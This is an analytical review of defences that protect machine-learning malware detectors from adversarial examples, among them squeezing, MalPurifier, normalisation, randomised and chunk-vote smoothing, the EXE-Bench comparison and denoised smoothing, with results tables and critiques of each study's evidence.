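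Squeezing lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.8% to 90.8%. The false positive rate rose by 0.1 points, which explains only 0.05 points of the drop because half of the test files were benign. The rest must be malware that the detector used to catch. Extra flags cannot cause missed malware, so the final verdict seems to come from the squeezed trace. A defender who kept the original verdict and used squeezing only to add flags would avoid these misses. The extra false positives would remain, at one benign file in a thousand, which is a hundred times the rate Kaspersky allowed for its whole network.

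By the same arithmetic, the GAN defence must have missed about two thirds of ordinary malware, since its accuracy was 64.6% and its false positive rate was 3.85%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that some of the generated traces consisted of a single repeated call, and concluded that the GANs had not learned what real traces look like.

Adversarial training looks much worse here than in the previous section, catching only 12% of the transferred examples. But Rosenberg and colleagues replaced 14,000 ordinary malicious files with one batch of 14,000 adversarial examples and retrained only once. This resembles a single round of Hu and Tan's experiment and leaves out the repeated search for new attacks that the min-max formula requires. The result is therefore weak evidence that squeezing is better than adversarial training done well.

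### Why were transferred examples harder to catch?

The transferred attack may matter most to a defender outside the vendor, because many attackers will not have the weights either. Squeezing missed just over half of the examples from this attack. This seems odd at first, because the attacker knew less than in the white-box case.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that examples that fool two different models are a different kind of example. These might, for instance, contain added calls close in meaning to calls already in the trace, so that squeezing changes little. The researchers left this for future work. They also say that defences usually did better against white-box examples than against transferred ones, but their results barely support this. Six of the eleven defences they tested, counting every type of ensemble, did better against white-box examples, and the other five did at least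 slightly better against transferred ones.

Squeezing, nearest neighbour and the ensembles that read different parts of the trace all did much worse on transferred examples. These defences work best when the alteration is small or finely tuned to the detector. A white-box attacker can use the detector's gradient to find the few calls that matter most, but the effect of such a precise choice is easy to disturb. An attacker working from a surrogate has to rely on calls that look benign to more than one model, and replacing those calls with near synonyms probably changes less. Rosenberg and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

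Similarly, for images, *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares a deepfake detector's scores before and after a filter smooths the picture. When the attack was made against that same detector, the difference separated attacked from clean fakes almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.7%. When the attack was made against another detector, the AUC fell to 87.2%. The AUC fell to 22.5%, far below guessing, when the clean images were real photographs saved with ordinary compression, because the filter changed the scores of these photographs more than those of the attacked images.

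That last result is a concern if such a check is used on software, because legitimate programs also go through tools that compress or disguise their code. A check that reacts to unusual details could easily mistake them for attacks. Rosenberg and colleagues reported false positives for all benign files together, so their results do not show whether the errors were concentrated in these programs.

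### Is a partial defence worth having?

Rosenberg and colleagues anticipate the objection that a security product has to stop every attack, and answer that this depends on what the attacker has. An attacker who wants to use one particular piece of malware, perhaps built for a single target, loses a lot of time if the defence catches it. If the attacker instead has a large stock of malware and needs only one piece to get through, any defence short of perfect detection would fail. They consider the second case less realistic.

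The second case does not require many adversarial examples, though. If each has an independent 13% chance of evading the defence, as white-box examples had against squeezing, an attacker with ten has a 75% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.87¹⁰). With transferred examples, which evaded squeezing 51% of the time, two give about the same chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a failed one may alert the defender, so these figures probably overstate the attacker's odds. They still suggest that the benefit depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets.

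Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that adaptive attacks are harder to carry out on malware than on images, because the altered program has to keep working, and that even a defence with a known bypass is better than none because it stops simpler attacks. Their own table includes an exception to the second claim. The undefended detector caught 77% of the examples from the random attack, which is about as simple as an attack can be, but only 41% were caught with the nearest-neighbour defence in place. Adding many random calls moved the malicious traces closer to benign ones in the training set, so the defence kept them from the detector, which would have recognised most of them.

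A defence that replaces the input can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one, which a defence that only adds flags never does. Anyone considering a cleaning step should therefore test it on weak attacks and unaltered malware as well as on the strongest attack available.

### MalPurifier

The methods in the 2019 comparison clean an input without learning from examples of attacks. *MalPurifier* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a network to undo attacks on Android malware detectors. Its main detector describes each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the sensitive functions it calls. The network is a denoising autoencoder, which compresses its input and learns to rebuild a clean version from a damaged one. It takes the app's feature list and outputs a corrected list, which the detector then classifies.

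Zhou and colleagues train the purifier on pairs of damaged and clean feature lists. They alter malicious apps by following the detector's gradient, in batches that range from no change to the strongest change their attack can produce, to prepare the purifier for both weak and strong attacks. Attackers have little reason to disguise a benign app as malware, so for benign apps the researchers instead flip a random 0.1% of the features, about 10 out of 10,000, and train the purifier to restore the original. Without this step, the purifier might mistake an unusual benign app for disguised malware and "restore" features that the app never had.

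If x is the clean list, x′ the damaged one and P(x′) the purifier's output, the training minimises

½ d(x, P(x′)) + ½ d(F(x), F(P(x′))),

where d is the mean squared difference and F(x) is the pattern of activity that x produces in one of the detector's inner layers. The first term rewards an output that resembles the original app. The second rewards an output that the detector processes in the same way as the original, because a small error in an important feature can matter more than many errors in unimportant ones.

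Zhou and colleagues call MalPurifier "plug-and-play" and it leaves the detector unchanged, but training it requires the detector's weights, because F and the gradient they use to alter the training apps both come from inside the detector. The purifier also has to sit between the feature extractor and the classifier, where a customer cannot put anything. A defender without the weights would have to train it on a surrogate.

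Zhou and colleagues tested the purifier on two collections of apps, Drebin (from before 2013) and a sample from Androzoo (from 2021). They tested eight kinds of automatic disguise, such as encrypting text or renaming classes. Without the purifier, the detector caught fewer than 1% of the disguised apps on Drebin and fewer than 6% on Androzoo. With the purifier, it caught all of them on Drebin and at least 95% on Androzoo for seven of the eight disguises, even though the purifier had not been trained on them. Against 12 attacks aimed at the detector by an attacker unaware of the purifier, the detector with the purifier caught at least 90.9% on Drebin and 99.2% on Androzoo.

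Against 17 attacks that took the purifier into account, the detector caught at least 90.9% of the altered apps on Drebin and 97.4% on Androzoo. A rival defence combines adversarial training with a separate detector for adversarial examples. Its detection rate fell as low as 77.4% and 40.4%, respectively, and it took roughly 30 to 40 times as long to train.

These attacks may not have been as strong as they could have been. On Drebin, the protected detector caught 95.08% of the malware when nobody attacked it. Eleven of the 17 adaptive attacks left this figure unchanged, four raised it, in one case to 100%, and only two lowered it. An attacker can always leave a file unaltered, so a competent attack should never make malware easier to catch. One common cause of this failure is that the defence distorts the gradient the attack follows, so the attack goes in the wrong direction while better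 alterations still exist. The results show that these particular attacks fail, but they don't show how well the purifier would work against stronger ones.

The purifier raised the false positive rate on ordinary apps from 0.51% to 2.55% on Drebin and from 0.32% to 2.30% on Androzoo. Zhou and colleagues consider this acceptable, and some adversarially trained detectors had comparable rates in the same test. On a million benign apps, though, the increase would mean about 20,000 extra false alarms. The purifier also slightly reduced the share of malware that the detector missed, from 8.1% to 7.1% on Drebin.

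Newer purifiers for other kinds of data are designed around how much the attacker knows. *FlowPure* (2025) presents two versions of one method. The first always gives the same output for the same input, can learn from known attacks, and does best against attackers who are unaware of it. The second adds random noise, and *FlowPure* reports that it outperforms earlier purifiers against attackers with full knowledge. MalPurifier resembles the first version because it learns from simulated attacks and always gives the same output for a given app.

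### Rewriting the program in a standard form

Squeezing and MalPurifier both work on features, which an outside defender usually cannot reach. Program normalisation works on the file itself. A normaliser N rewrites a program into a standard form, for instance by removing code that can never run, giving every function a neutral name or undoing known disguises. If an alteration a satisfies

N(a(x)) = N(x),

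then f(N(a(x))) = f(N(x)), and the alteration has no effect on the verdict. This holds for any detector f and for any number of such alterations in a row, much like the guarantee that ERDALT gets by training.

The defender only needs to submit the normalised copy and read the label. With a static detector, the copy does not have to run, so the normaliser can delete parts of the file quite aggressively. It could in principle remove many of the alterations that MalPurifier learns to undo, such as function calls placed in code that never runs.

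It is hard to find a normaliser N that covers what attackers do. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so some disguises will always survive. Normalisation also changes benign files. A detector trained on ordinary software may flag a benign program that has been stripped and renamed, and a customer can't retrain the detector on normalised files.

Attackers have also anticipated this kind of defence. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an attack on an Android detector that uses only changes that survive preprocessing. It also describes malicious PDF files built so that the detector's feature extractor misses an object that the PDF reader opens. A normaliser also has to parse the file, so similar tricks could work against it.

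The survey gives the removal of disguises as an example of what it calls input transformation, but both malware defences it reviews under that heading work on features. One drops features at random during both training and use, so it requires retraining. The other turns yes-or-no features into real numbers and compresses them. A customer can't judge from either how well a normaliser would work in front of a closed product.

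### Does it only work against attackers who know little?

Li and colleagues also conclude in their survey that "sanitizing", which they define as flagging adversarial files, is effective against black-box and grey-box attacks but not white-box ones. Squeezing and adversarial signatures both flag files in this way.

The survey lists only four studies behind this conclusion, and they fit it only loosely. The first concerns a different problem, attackers who corrupt the training data, and its filter held up against an attacker with full knowledge. The second treats disagreement within a group of classifiers as a sign of attack, the third lowers the detection threshold and limits queries, and the fourth learns to recognise the alterations that a particular attack makes. As the survey describes them, none of these three was tested against a white-box attacker. An improved search, which the survey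 classes as black-box, defeated the third.

The 2019 comparison is a better test, but its terms differ from the survey's. In the survey, a white-box attacker knows both the detector and the defence. Rosenberg and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows only the detector, which the survey would call grey-box. Their adaptive attacker is the survey's white-box one. In the survey's terms, squeezing caught 87% of grey-box examples and 39% of white-box ones, while adversarial signatures caught 75% and 12%. These results support the second half of the conclusion. The first half is too generous, since squeezing caught fewer than half of the transferred examples, which came from an attacker without the detector's weights.

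MalPurifier is a poor counterexample to the survey's conclusion, although it scored at least 90.9% against attackers who knew everything. The adaptive attacks used to test it were weak, and the conclusion does not strictly apply to it because it cleans files rather than flagging them.

In the 2019 results, knowing about the defence helped the attacker far more than knowing the detector's weights. A check that one customer adds privately therefore has an advantage over one the vendor builds in. An attacker can buy the product and study its built-in checks, but malware tuned against that copy would not be tuned to evade the private check. The advantage lasts only until attackers learn that the check exists, for example by noticing that files which pass their own copy keep failing at that customer.

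## Can voting over randomly altered copies give a guarantee?

A certificate is a proof that no change of a stated type or up to a stated size can alter the verdict on a file, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Tests of defences such as squeezing and MalPurifier cannot give this guarantee, because a stronger attack might still succeed.

Randomised smoothing is a leading way to obtain such proofs for neural networks. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a file, has the detector label each one, and returns the majority verdict. If the random alterations are heavy enough, they usually mask the attacker's changes, so most copies of the attacked file look just like copies of the original and get the same labels. The attacker can then change the verdict only if the vote on the original file was fairly close.

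The guarantee is strongest when the vote is one-sided and the alterations are heavy. But heavy alterations make files harder to classify, which limits every version of the method.

### Why Gaussian noise does not suit programs

For images, the defender usually adds Gaussian noise, which means a random number for each pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of the copies get the majority label, the verdict cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

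R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

This doesn't work for programs because a byte, like a function call, can't be changed slightly. The formula also assumes that all inputs have the same length. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a program, every later byte shifts by one position, and a position-by-position comparison would count this as a change to nearly the whole file.

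Edit distance is a more suitable measure. It is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another, so inserting one byte always counts as one edit.

### Deleting bytes at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) replaced the noise with random deletion. The method makes many copies of a file, removes each byte from each copy with probability q, joins the remaining bytes, and takes a vote over the altered copies.

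The certificate follows from a short argument. Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes, and the defender then deletes the same random positions from the original file and the altered one. With probability qʳ, the deleted positions include all r of the changed bytes, and the two copies are identical. In the other cases, assume the worst, which is that the detector labels every copy of the altered file benign. If a share μ of the original's copies got the label "malicious", then at least μ − (1 − qʳ) of the altered file's copies get it too. The majority holds if

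μ − 1 + qʳ ≥ ½,

and solving for r gives the largest number of edits that the certificate covers:

r* = ⌊ log(3/2 − μ) / log q ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius also covers insertions and deletions. Their proof compares both files with the longest sequence of bytes that occurs in both in the same order.

With q = 0.995 and 90% of the votes, the radius is 101 bytes. A unanimous vote gives 138 bytes, the largest radius any detector can reach at this deletion rate. The table compares this maximum with the results for MalConv, the raw-byte detector that the rewriting attack of Li and colleagues easily beat. The median radius is for all files in the test set, and the last column comes from the formula.

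| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Radius for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The vote on a typical file is already almost unanimous, so a better network would hardly extend the guarantee for that file. Only deleting more bytes would extend it much further, and accuracy falls sharply when more than 99.5% of bytes are deleted.

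At that rate, a one-megabyte program shrinks to about 5,000 scattered bytes, so it is surprising that the network works at all. The malware in this collection may be unusually easy to recognise from coarse patterns. On a second collection, from VirusTotal, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% when the method deleted 97% of the bytes, and to 86.9% when it deleted 99%.

The defender has to estimate μ from a sample of copies. The method computes a cautious lower bound on the vote share, so each certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty. The sampling takes roughly 1,000 to 10,000 queries per file, while checking every possible alteration of up to 128 bytes would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries.

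Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that the detector classifies 91% of the test files correctly and provably keeps doing so after any 128 edits. To show that this distance matters, they ran a widely used kind of hand-written detection rule on a sample of files and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. This shows how easily an attacker could evade those rules, but not how many bytes it takes to fool a neural network. Attackers who target networks often add thousands of bytes, while the median certified radius is 137 bytes, about 0.06% of a file's size.

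The defender can extend the guarantee for malware by lowering the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict below half. Huang and colleagues reached a median radius of 582 bytes for malicious files this way without losing accuracy. According to the formula, that radius requires flagging a file when only about one in twenty of its altered copies is classified as malicious. The lower threshold shrinks the guarantee for benign files, but this matters little because attackers rarely want a harmless file flagged.

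An attack that exceeds the certified radius may still fail, because the proof covers only attacks within it. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them produced files well outside the radius. Four of the six attacks still succeeded less often against the smoothed network than against the ordinary one.

### Masking bytes at random

A defender can also hide some of a file's bytes without changing its length. In *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023) replaced a random 20% of the bytes with a padding symbol, which the network treats as missing information. They trained MalConv on masked files, then classified each new file by a vote over the model's predictions on masked copies of it.

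Masking lowered accuracy only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.6% on the test set. It helped considerably against three attacks that add content, all guided by the detector's output. One attack fills enlarged gaps between the program's sections. The ordinary network detected 14% of its files and the masked one 81%, though this test used only 100 malicious files. Against another attack, GAMMA, which adds material from benign programs, the ordinary network detected 36% to 56% of files and the masked one 66% to 79%, depending on the settings.

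These results come without a certificate, and by the same argument as for deletion, 20% masking could not give one. A changed byte stays visible in 80% of the copies, so a single change could in principle overturn a unanimous vote. To certify a radius of one byte, the defender has to hide or remove at least half of the file. Huang and colleagues computed certificates for a masking method at high rates, but these cover only substitutions. When the masking and deletion rates were equal, deletion had higher certified accuracy at every radius.

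The practical benefit of masking was also unreliable. When Gibert and others retested the defence in 2024, with the same 20% masking and 20 copies per file, it caught 24.2% of the GAMMA files, compared with 26.2% for MalConv alone. Against the attack on gaps between sections, the defence caught 25.2% and MalConv alone caught 22.2%. Masking helped two other networks in the new test, so its effect seems to depend a lot on the network and how the attack is tuned.

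### Voting over chunks

Attackers usually add or overwrite content in a few places in a program rather than changing single bytes scattered through it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) designed a vote for this situation. They cut the file into consecutive chunks of z bytes, have the network label each chunk separately, and take the majority label. The vote is deterministic, so the certificate is exact and needs no sampling. Only in training are chunks placed at random, with the network learning from one chunk of each file at a time.

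Suppose m chunks get the label "malicious" and b get "benign", and the attacker can touch at most D chunks. In the worst case, D malicious votes become benign, leaving m − D against b + D. The malicious verdict stands if

m − D > b + D, or m − b > 2D.

With 31 malicious and 9 benign votes, the verdict survives changes to 10 chunks, because the vote would be 21 to 19 at worst. Changes to 11 chunks could produce a tie, but Gibert and colleagues count ties as malicious, so under their rule the verdict survives those as well.

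Overwriting p bytes in a row touches at most ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra chunk is needed because the change may begin partway through a chunk. With 512-byte chunks, the example file is 20,480 bytes long, and an allowance of 10 chunks covers any 4,608 consecutive bytes, more than a fifth of the file. This is far more than random deletion can certify. However, changing ten single bytes in ten different chunks uses up the same allowance, so the guarantee is weak against attacks that rewrite instructions throughout a program.

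Inserted content needs an extra step, because it would otherwise shift everything after it and change every later chunk. Before the vote, the defence pads the headers and each section with zeros until their lengths are multiples of z. New content then fills chunks of its own and leaves the others as they were. If it fills E new chunks that all get the label "benign", the vote becomes m against b + E, and the verdict stands if

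m − b > E.

In the example, the attacker can add 21 chunks, or 10,752 bytes, and still lose the vote 31 to 30. Inserting chunks reduces the lead half as fast as overwriting them because it adds benign votes without removing malicious ones.

The inserted content may also run into an existing chunk that was only partly full. That chunk's vote can change, which reduces the lead by two more votes. Gibert and colleagues' condition for insertions allows for a loss of only one vote here, so it appears to be one vote too lenient in such cases. This matters only for files whose lead is exactly at the limit, and it should hardly affect their results.

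The training and test data were about 77,000 Windows programs of at most one megabyte. With 512-byte chunks, MalConv's test accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for the ordinary network. The table shows certified accuracy, with the attacker's content measured as a share of the original file.

| Attacker's content | Overwriting | Inserting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the file | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
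| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | not applicable | 43.1% |
| 100% | not applicable | 0% |

Smaller chunks generally give better guarantees because they produce more votes. A 10,000-byte file split into 4,096-byte chunks has only three, and a change across one boundary could decide the verdict.

### Attacks on the chunk vote

Gibert and colleagues also altered 500 malicious files to evade detection, using the detector's score to refine each one over at most 50 rounds. The table shows the share of these files that MalConv caught with each defence. The last column shows the share that the chunk certificate guarantees will be caught, whatever content is added.

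| Attack | No defence | Masking | Deletion | Chunk vote | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes inserted after the headers | 35.6% | 49.2% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| GAMMA, ten added sections | 26.2% | 24.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Several methods combined | 33.0% | 25.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The search for effective content was not very strong. The undefended network caught more files from the combined attack, which both adds sections and enlarges gaps, than from either method alone. An attacker with more options should never do worse, so a longer search would probably have lowered most of these figures. Apart from the rare cases at the limit, a longer search could not push the chunk vote below the certified column, because the certified figures do not depend on how well the attacker searches.

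The deletion column is weak evidence about the method of Huang and colleagues, because this version removed only 3% of the bytes, and at that rate the formula cannot certify even one byte. Gibert and colleagues believed this was the original setting, but Huang and colleagues removed between 90% and 99.9%. One of their settings was 97%, so somebody may have confused the share deleted with the share kept.

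Chunk voting is also faster than the random methods. On an ordinary processor, MalConv took 0.013 seconds per file without a defence, 0.054 with chunk voting, 0.27 to 0.29 with 20 random copies, and about 1.5 with 100. The vote also shows which parts of a file look malicious, which could help an analyst.

### Adding more content than the certificate covers

Even a unanimous chunk vote loses its guarantee once the attacker adds as much content as the original file contains. If the detector classifies all 40 chunks of a file as malicious, adding 40 benign chunks produces a tie, and adding one more reverses the verdict. The attacker needs only enough content that the detector classifies as benign, not the model's weights or a careful search. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and detection fell significantly when they inserted benign code at least as large as the original file.

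This is a serious limit for malware because attackers can easily add content in bulk. It is worst for small programs, since doubling a 20-kilobyte file takes only 20 kilobytes of benign code, less than an attacker might add anyway.

The majority rule causes part of the problem. A detector could instead flag a file when at least a fixed number of chunks look malicious, and adding chunks could never reduce the count of malicious-looking ones. But large benign files have more chunks and so more chances of a wrong label, which would raise false alarms. The majority rule may also work poorly when the harmful code is a small part of a large legitimate program, since most of the chunks are then benign.

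### Certifying groups of features

The methods above all work on raw bytes. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, instead apply smoothing to a program's features and aim to cover arbitrary classifiers. They describe each Windows program by 2,381 numerical features, such as statistics about its bytes, text strings and sections, and divide these into groups of about 50. To make an altered copy, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. The classifier, a set of gradient-boosted trees, trains on such copies of the malware and votes over 50 copies of each new program.

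They use the votes to compute a lower bound on the share of copies that agrees with the majority, then put that bound into the Gaussian formula. In their example, 90 of 100 copies get the label "malicious", and the lower bound is about 0.78. With σ = 0.3, the radius is 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.78), or about 0.23.

This use of the formula is hard to justify. Its proof requires Gaussian noise on every feature, but here most features get no noise and whole groups become zero. Giri and colleagues do not prove that the formula holds for their mixture. The certified radius is also very small if the features include plain counts, since adding a text string would change a count by 1, more than four times the radius. Even a valid certificate of this size would guarantee little about changes to an actual program, and the radius is better read as a measure of the classifier's confidence.

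Their experiments support the weaker claim that the smoothed classifier tolerates random noise. When noise affected 40% of the feature groups, the ordinary classifier detected 87.0% of the malware and the smoothed one detected 99.6%. But the smoothed classifier had been trained on similar noise, and random noise is a much weaker test than an attacker who chooses the changes.

Giri and colleagues also tried a more realistic test, using a tool that rewrites a program's code while preserving its behaviour. The ordinary classifier still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. Their results differed clearly only when the researchers added random noise to the features of the rewritten programs.

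To test the claim about arbitrary classifiers, they repeated the experiment on MalConv, adding the noise to the network's internal representation of the bytes. The smoothed version was again more resistant to random damage. The method may therefore suit several types of model, but its user has to train the model and, for MalConv, add noise inside the network.

### EXE-Bench

Developers of these defences mostly tested them on their own data with their own choice of attacks. For the benchmark *EXE-Bench* (July 2026), Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same collection of about 750,000 programs and compared them. One detector uses gradient-boosted trees on features that engineers designed, and five are neural networks that read raw bytes or an image of the file. The other 24 are smoothed versions of four of those networks, made by deletion, masking or one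 of four ways of dividing a file into chunks.

Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their average:

- Performance is the F1 score on test files from the same period as the training data.
- Stability is the average F1 score on newer programs, dated from 2019 to 2022 and grouped into four-month periods, with more weight for periods that contain more files.
- Robustness measures the share of altered malware that the detector catches as the number of changed bytes increases. It is the area under that curve, divided by the largest possible area.
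- Speed is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time in seconds to classify a file on an ordinary processor.

The robustness score uses three kinds of attack on 5,000 programs. One overwrites an old part of the header that Windows keeps for compatibility, one inserts content after the headers, and the third, GAMMA, is run at several strengths and adds as many as 50 sections. All three use the detector's answers to improve a file, with at most 500 queries.

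The table shows a selection of the results. "Chunks" means the version with chunks of a fixed size.

| Detector | Performance | Stability | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on designed features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
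| BBDnn, masking | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| MalConv, chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| MalConv, deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| NGramConv, chunks | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| AvastStyleConv, chunks | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
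| ResNet18 (image of the file) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Smoothing lowered the robustness score of BBDnn, the strongest network, from 0.79 to 0.62 at best. It also lowered MalConv's score, but raised those of AvastStyleConv and NGramConv, the two weakest networks that Ponte and colleagues smoothed. Both still scored below 0.2, so they would fail against most large additions.

BBDnn's score may overstate its robustness. The network reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, as the FireEye detector does, so it may never process much of the content that GAMMA adds. An attacker who concentrated on the first 100 kilobytes might do much better.

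These results seem to contradict the 2024 test, where chunk voting protected MalConv almost completely. The way EXE-Bench computes robustness probably explains much of the difference. Its curve extends to several megabytes of added content, so the first few kilobytes, which the certificates cover best, contribute very little to the area under it. For most of the curve, the attacker has added more content than many of the original files contain, and a majority vote over chunks fails there by design. Chunk size also matters, because chunks of 32,768 bytes, the example Ponte and colleagues give, produce far fewer votes than chunks of 512 bytes.

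Voting over 100 random copies was also slow. A speed score of 0.05 corresponds to about three seconds per file, while the chunk versions took around a hundredth of a second. Measuring certified accuracy for deletion would have required about 4,000 copies of each file, so Ponte and colleagues left that measure out. The overall ranking depends heavily on how much speed matters to the user. Without the speed score, BBDnn with deletion would rise from 22nd place to fourth.

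An important gap in the comparison is that the smoothed models faced only transferred attacks, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computing time. The unsmoothed models faced direct attacks as well. An attack designed for a smoothed model would probably do better, so the smoothed models' robustness scores may be too high. If they are, BBDnn lost more from smoothing than reported, and the weaker networks gained less. The models also did not all run at the same false positive rate, because the smoothed models kept their majority rule while Ponte and colleagues set the other detectors to a rate of 1%.

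### Does smoothing work on a detector that nobody can retrain?

Voting itself requires only the detector's label for each altered copy. The proof for random deletion doesn't depend on the detector's internals, and Huang and colleagues point out that being able to query the detector is enough. A customer who can submit enough altered copies could therefore compute a valid certificate for a closed product.

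However, the certificate guarantees only that the verdict is stable, and a stable verdict can be wrong. Suppose a product cannot recognise malware once 99.5% of the bytes are missing, and labels every such copy benign. The vote on a malicious file would then be unanimously benign, and the customer would get a certificate that no set of 138 edits can change this wrong verdict.

Developers avoid this by training the detector on altered files, and all the defences in this section rely on such training. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier research on images, explain that smoothing "generally performs poorly" for models with ordinary training. An outside defender cannot train somebody else's product on altered files.

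Giri and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for malware. They randomly corrupted bytes in the test files of a MalConv network that they had apparently trained in the ordinary way. The network classified 97.2% of the files correctly at 10% corruption, but only 65.5% at 40%, when it labelled almost everything malicious. Their figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 2% on clean files to 5% at 10% corruption and nearly 70% at 40%. They did not take a vote over corrupted copies with this network. A vote might have corrected some of the errors, but it can't help much when the network labels most copies of a benign file malicious.

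A guarantee requires much heavier alteration than this. Deletion has to remove at least half of a file's bytes to guarantee against a single edit, and 99% to guarantee against 68. The alterations that an ordinary detector tolerates are therefore probably too light to give a guarantee, though a vote over lightly altered copies might still stop some attacks in practice. Many commercial products also parse a file's structure before judging it. A 512-byte chunk from the middle of a program lacks that structure, and a file that has lost 99% of its bytes no longer has a readable header. The defender could leave the headers unaltered, but the guarantee would then not cover changes to them.

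A defender could put a denoiser, which repairs altered copies, in front of the fixed model, but would have to train the denoiser. The defender could instead train a small smoothed detector on public data and run it beside the product. If the defender blocks every file that either detector flags, any file with a malicious certificate from the second detector stays blocked, whatever the product decides. This gives a guarantee without access to the product's model, but only for malware that the second detector recognises, and the second detector's false alarms add to the product's.

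## Can a defence be learned from the detector's answers alone?

A denoiser that repairs randomly altered files could make smoothing work on a detector that nobody can retrain, but the most useful way to train one requires knowing how the detector responds to the repaired files. A vendor can compute that response from the detector's weights, while an outside defender has to infer it from answers to queries. Nearly all the research on how to do this concerns images.

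### Denoised smoothing

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser D in front of a fixed image classifier f. They add Gaussian noise δ to an image many times, let D clean each noisy copy, and return the label c for which

P[ f(D(x + δ)) = c ]

is highest. The certificate for Gaussian smoothing holds for any classifier, and D and f together are just another classifier, so the certificate holds for the pair however good or bad D is. A poor denoiser only makes the vote closer, which shrinks the certified radius. D also never has to find or remove the attacker's changes. It removes noise that the defender added, which is an easier task because the defender knows exactly how that noise is distributed.

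Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two losses. The first is the average squared difference between the cleaned image and the original,

E ‖D(x + δ) − x‖².

The second, the stability loss, is

E ℓ( f(D(x + δ)), f(x) ),

where ℓ is large when the classifier gives the cleaned image a low probability of having the original's label. Neither loss uses true labels. The first does not use the classifier either, so a defender could train on it without a single query. The second rewards the denoiser for keeping the details that affect the verdict. Denoisers trained with it left strange artefacts in the pictures but produced better certificates. Its drawback is that the target is the classifier's own answer, so if f misclassifies the original image, D learns to preserve the mistake.

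Reducing the stability loss normally requires gradients from inside f. For closed classifiers, Salman and colleagues took the gradients from surrogate models instead. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
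|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without a denoiser | 7% | 3% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained on surrogates | 45% | 20% | 31% |
| Denoiser trained on the classifier itself | 56% | 41% | 33% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59% | 45% | 52% |

On ImageNet, using surrogates barely reduced certified accuracy, but that test was easy because the surrogates were smaller versions of the classifier they stood in for. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, using surrogates halved certified accuracy.

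Salman and colleagues also tried their denoisers on the image-recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. They certified 100 images on each service, using only 100 noisy copies of each image to limit the cost. Every denoiser did better than smoothing alone, and those trained on surrogates with the stability loss generally did best. This is good evidence that an outsider can protect a commercial classifier, at least if public models for the same task exist.

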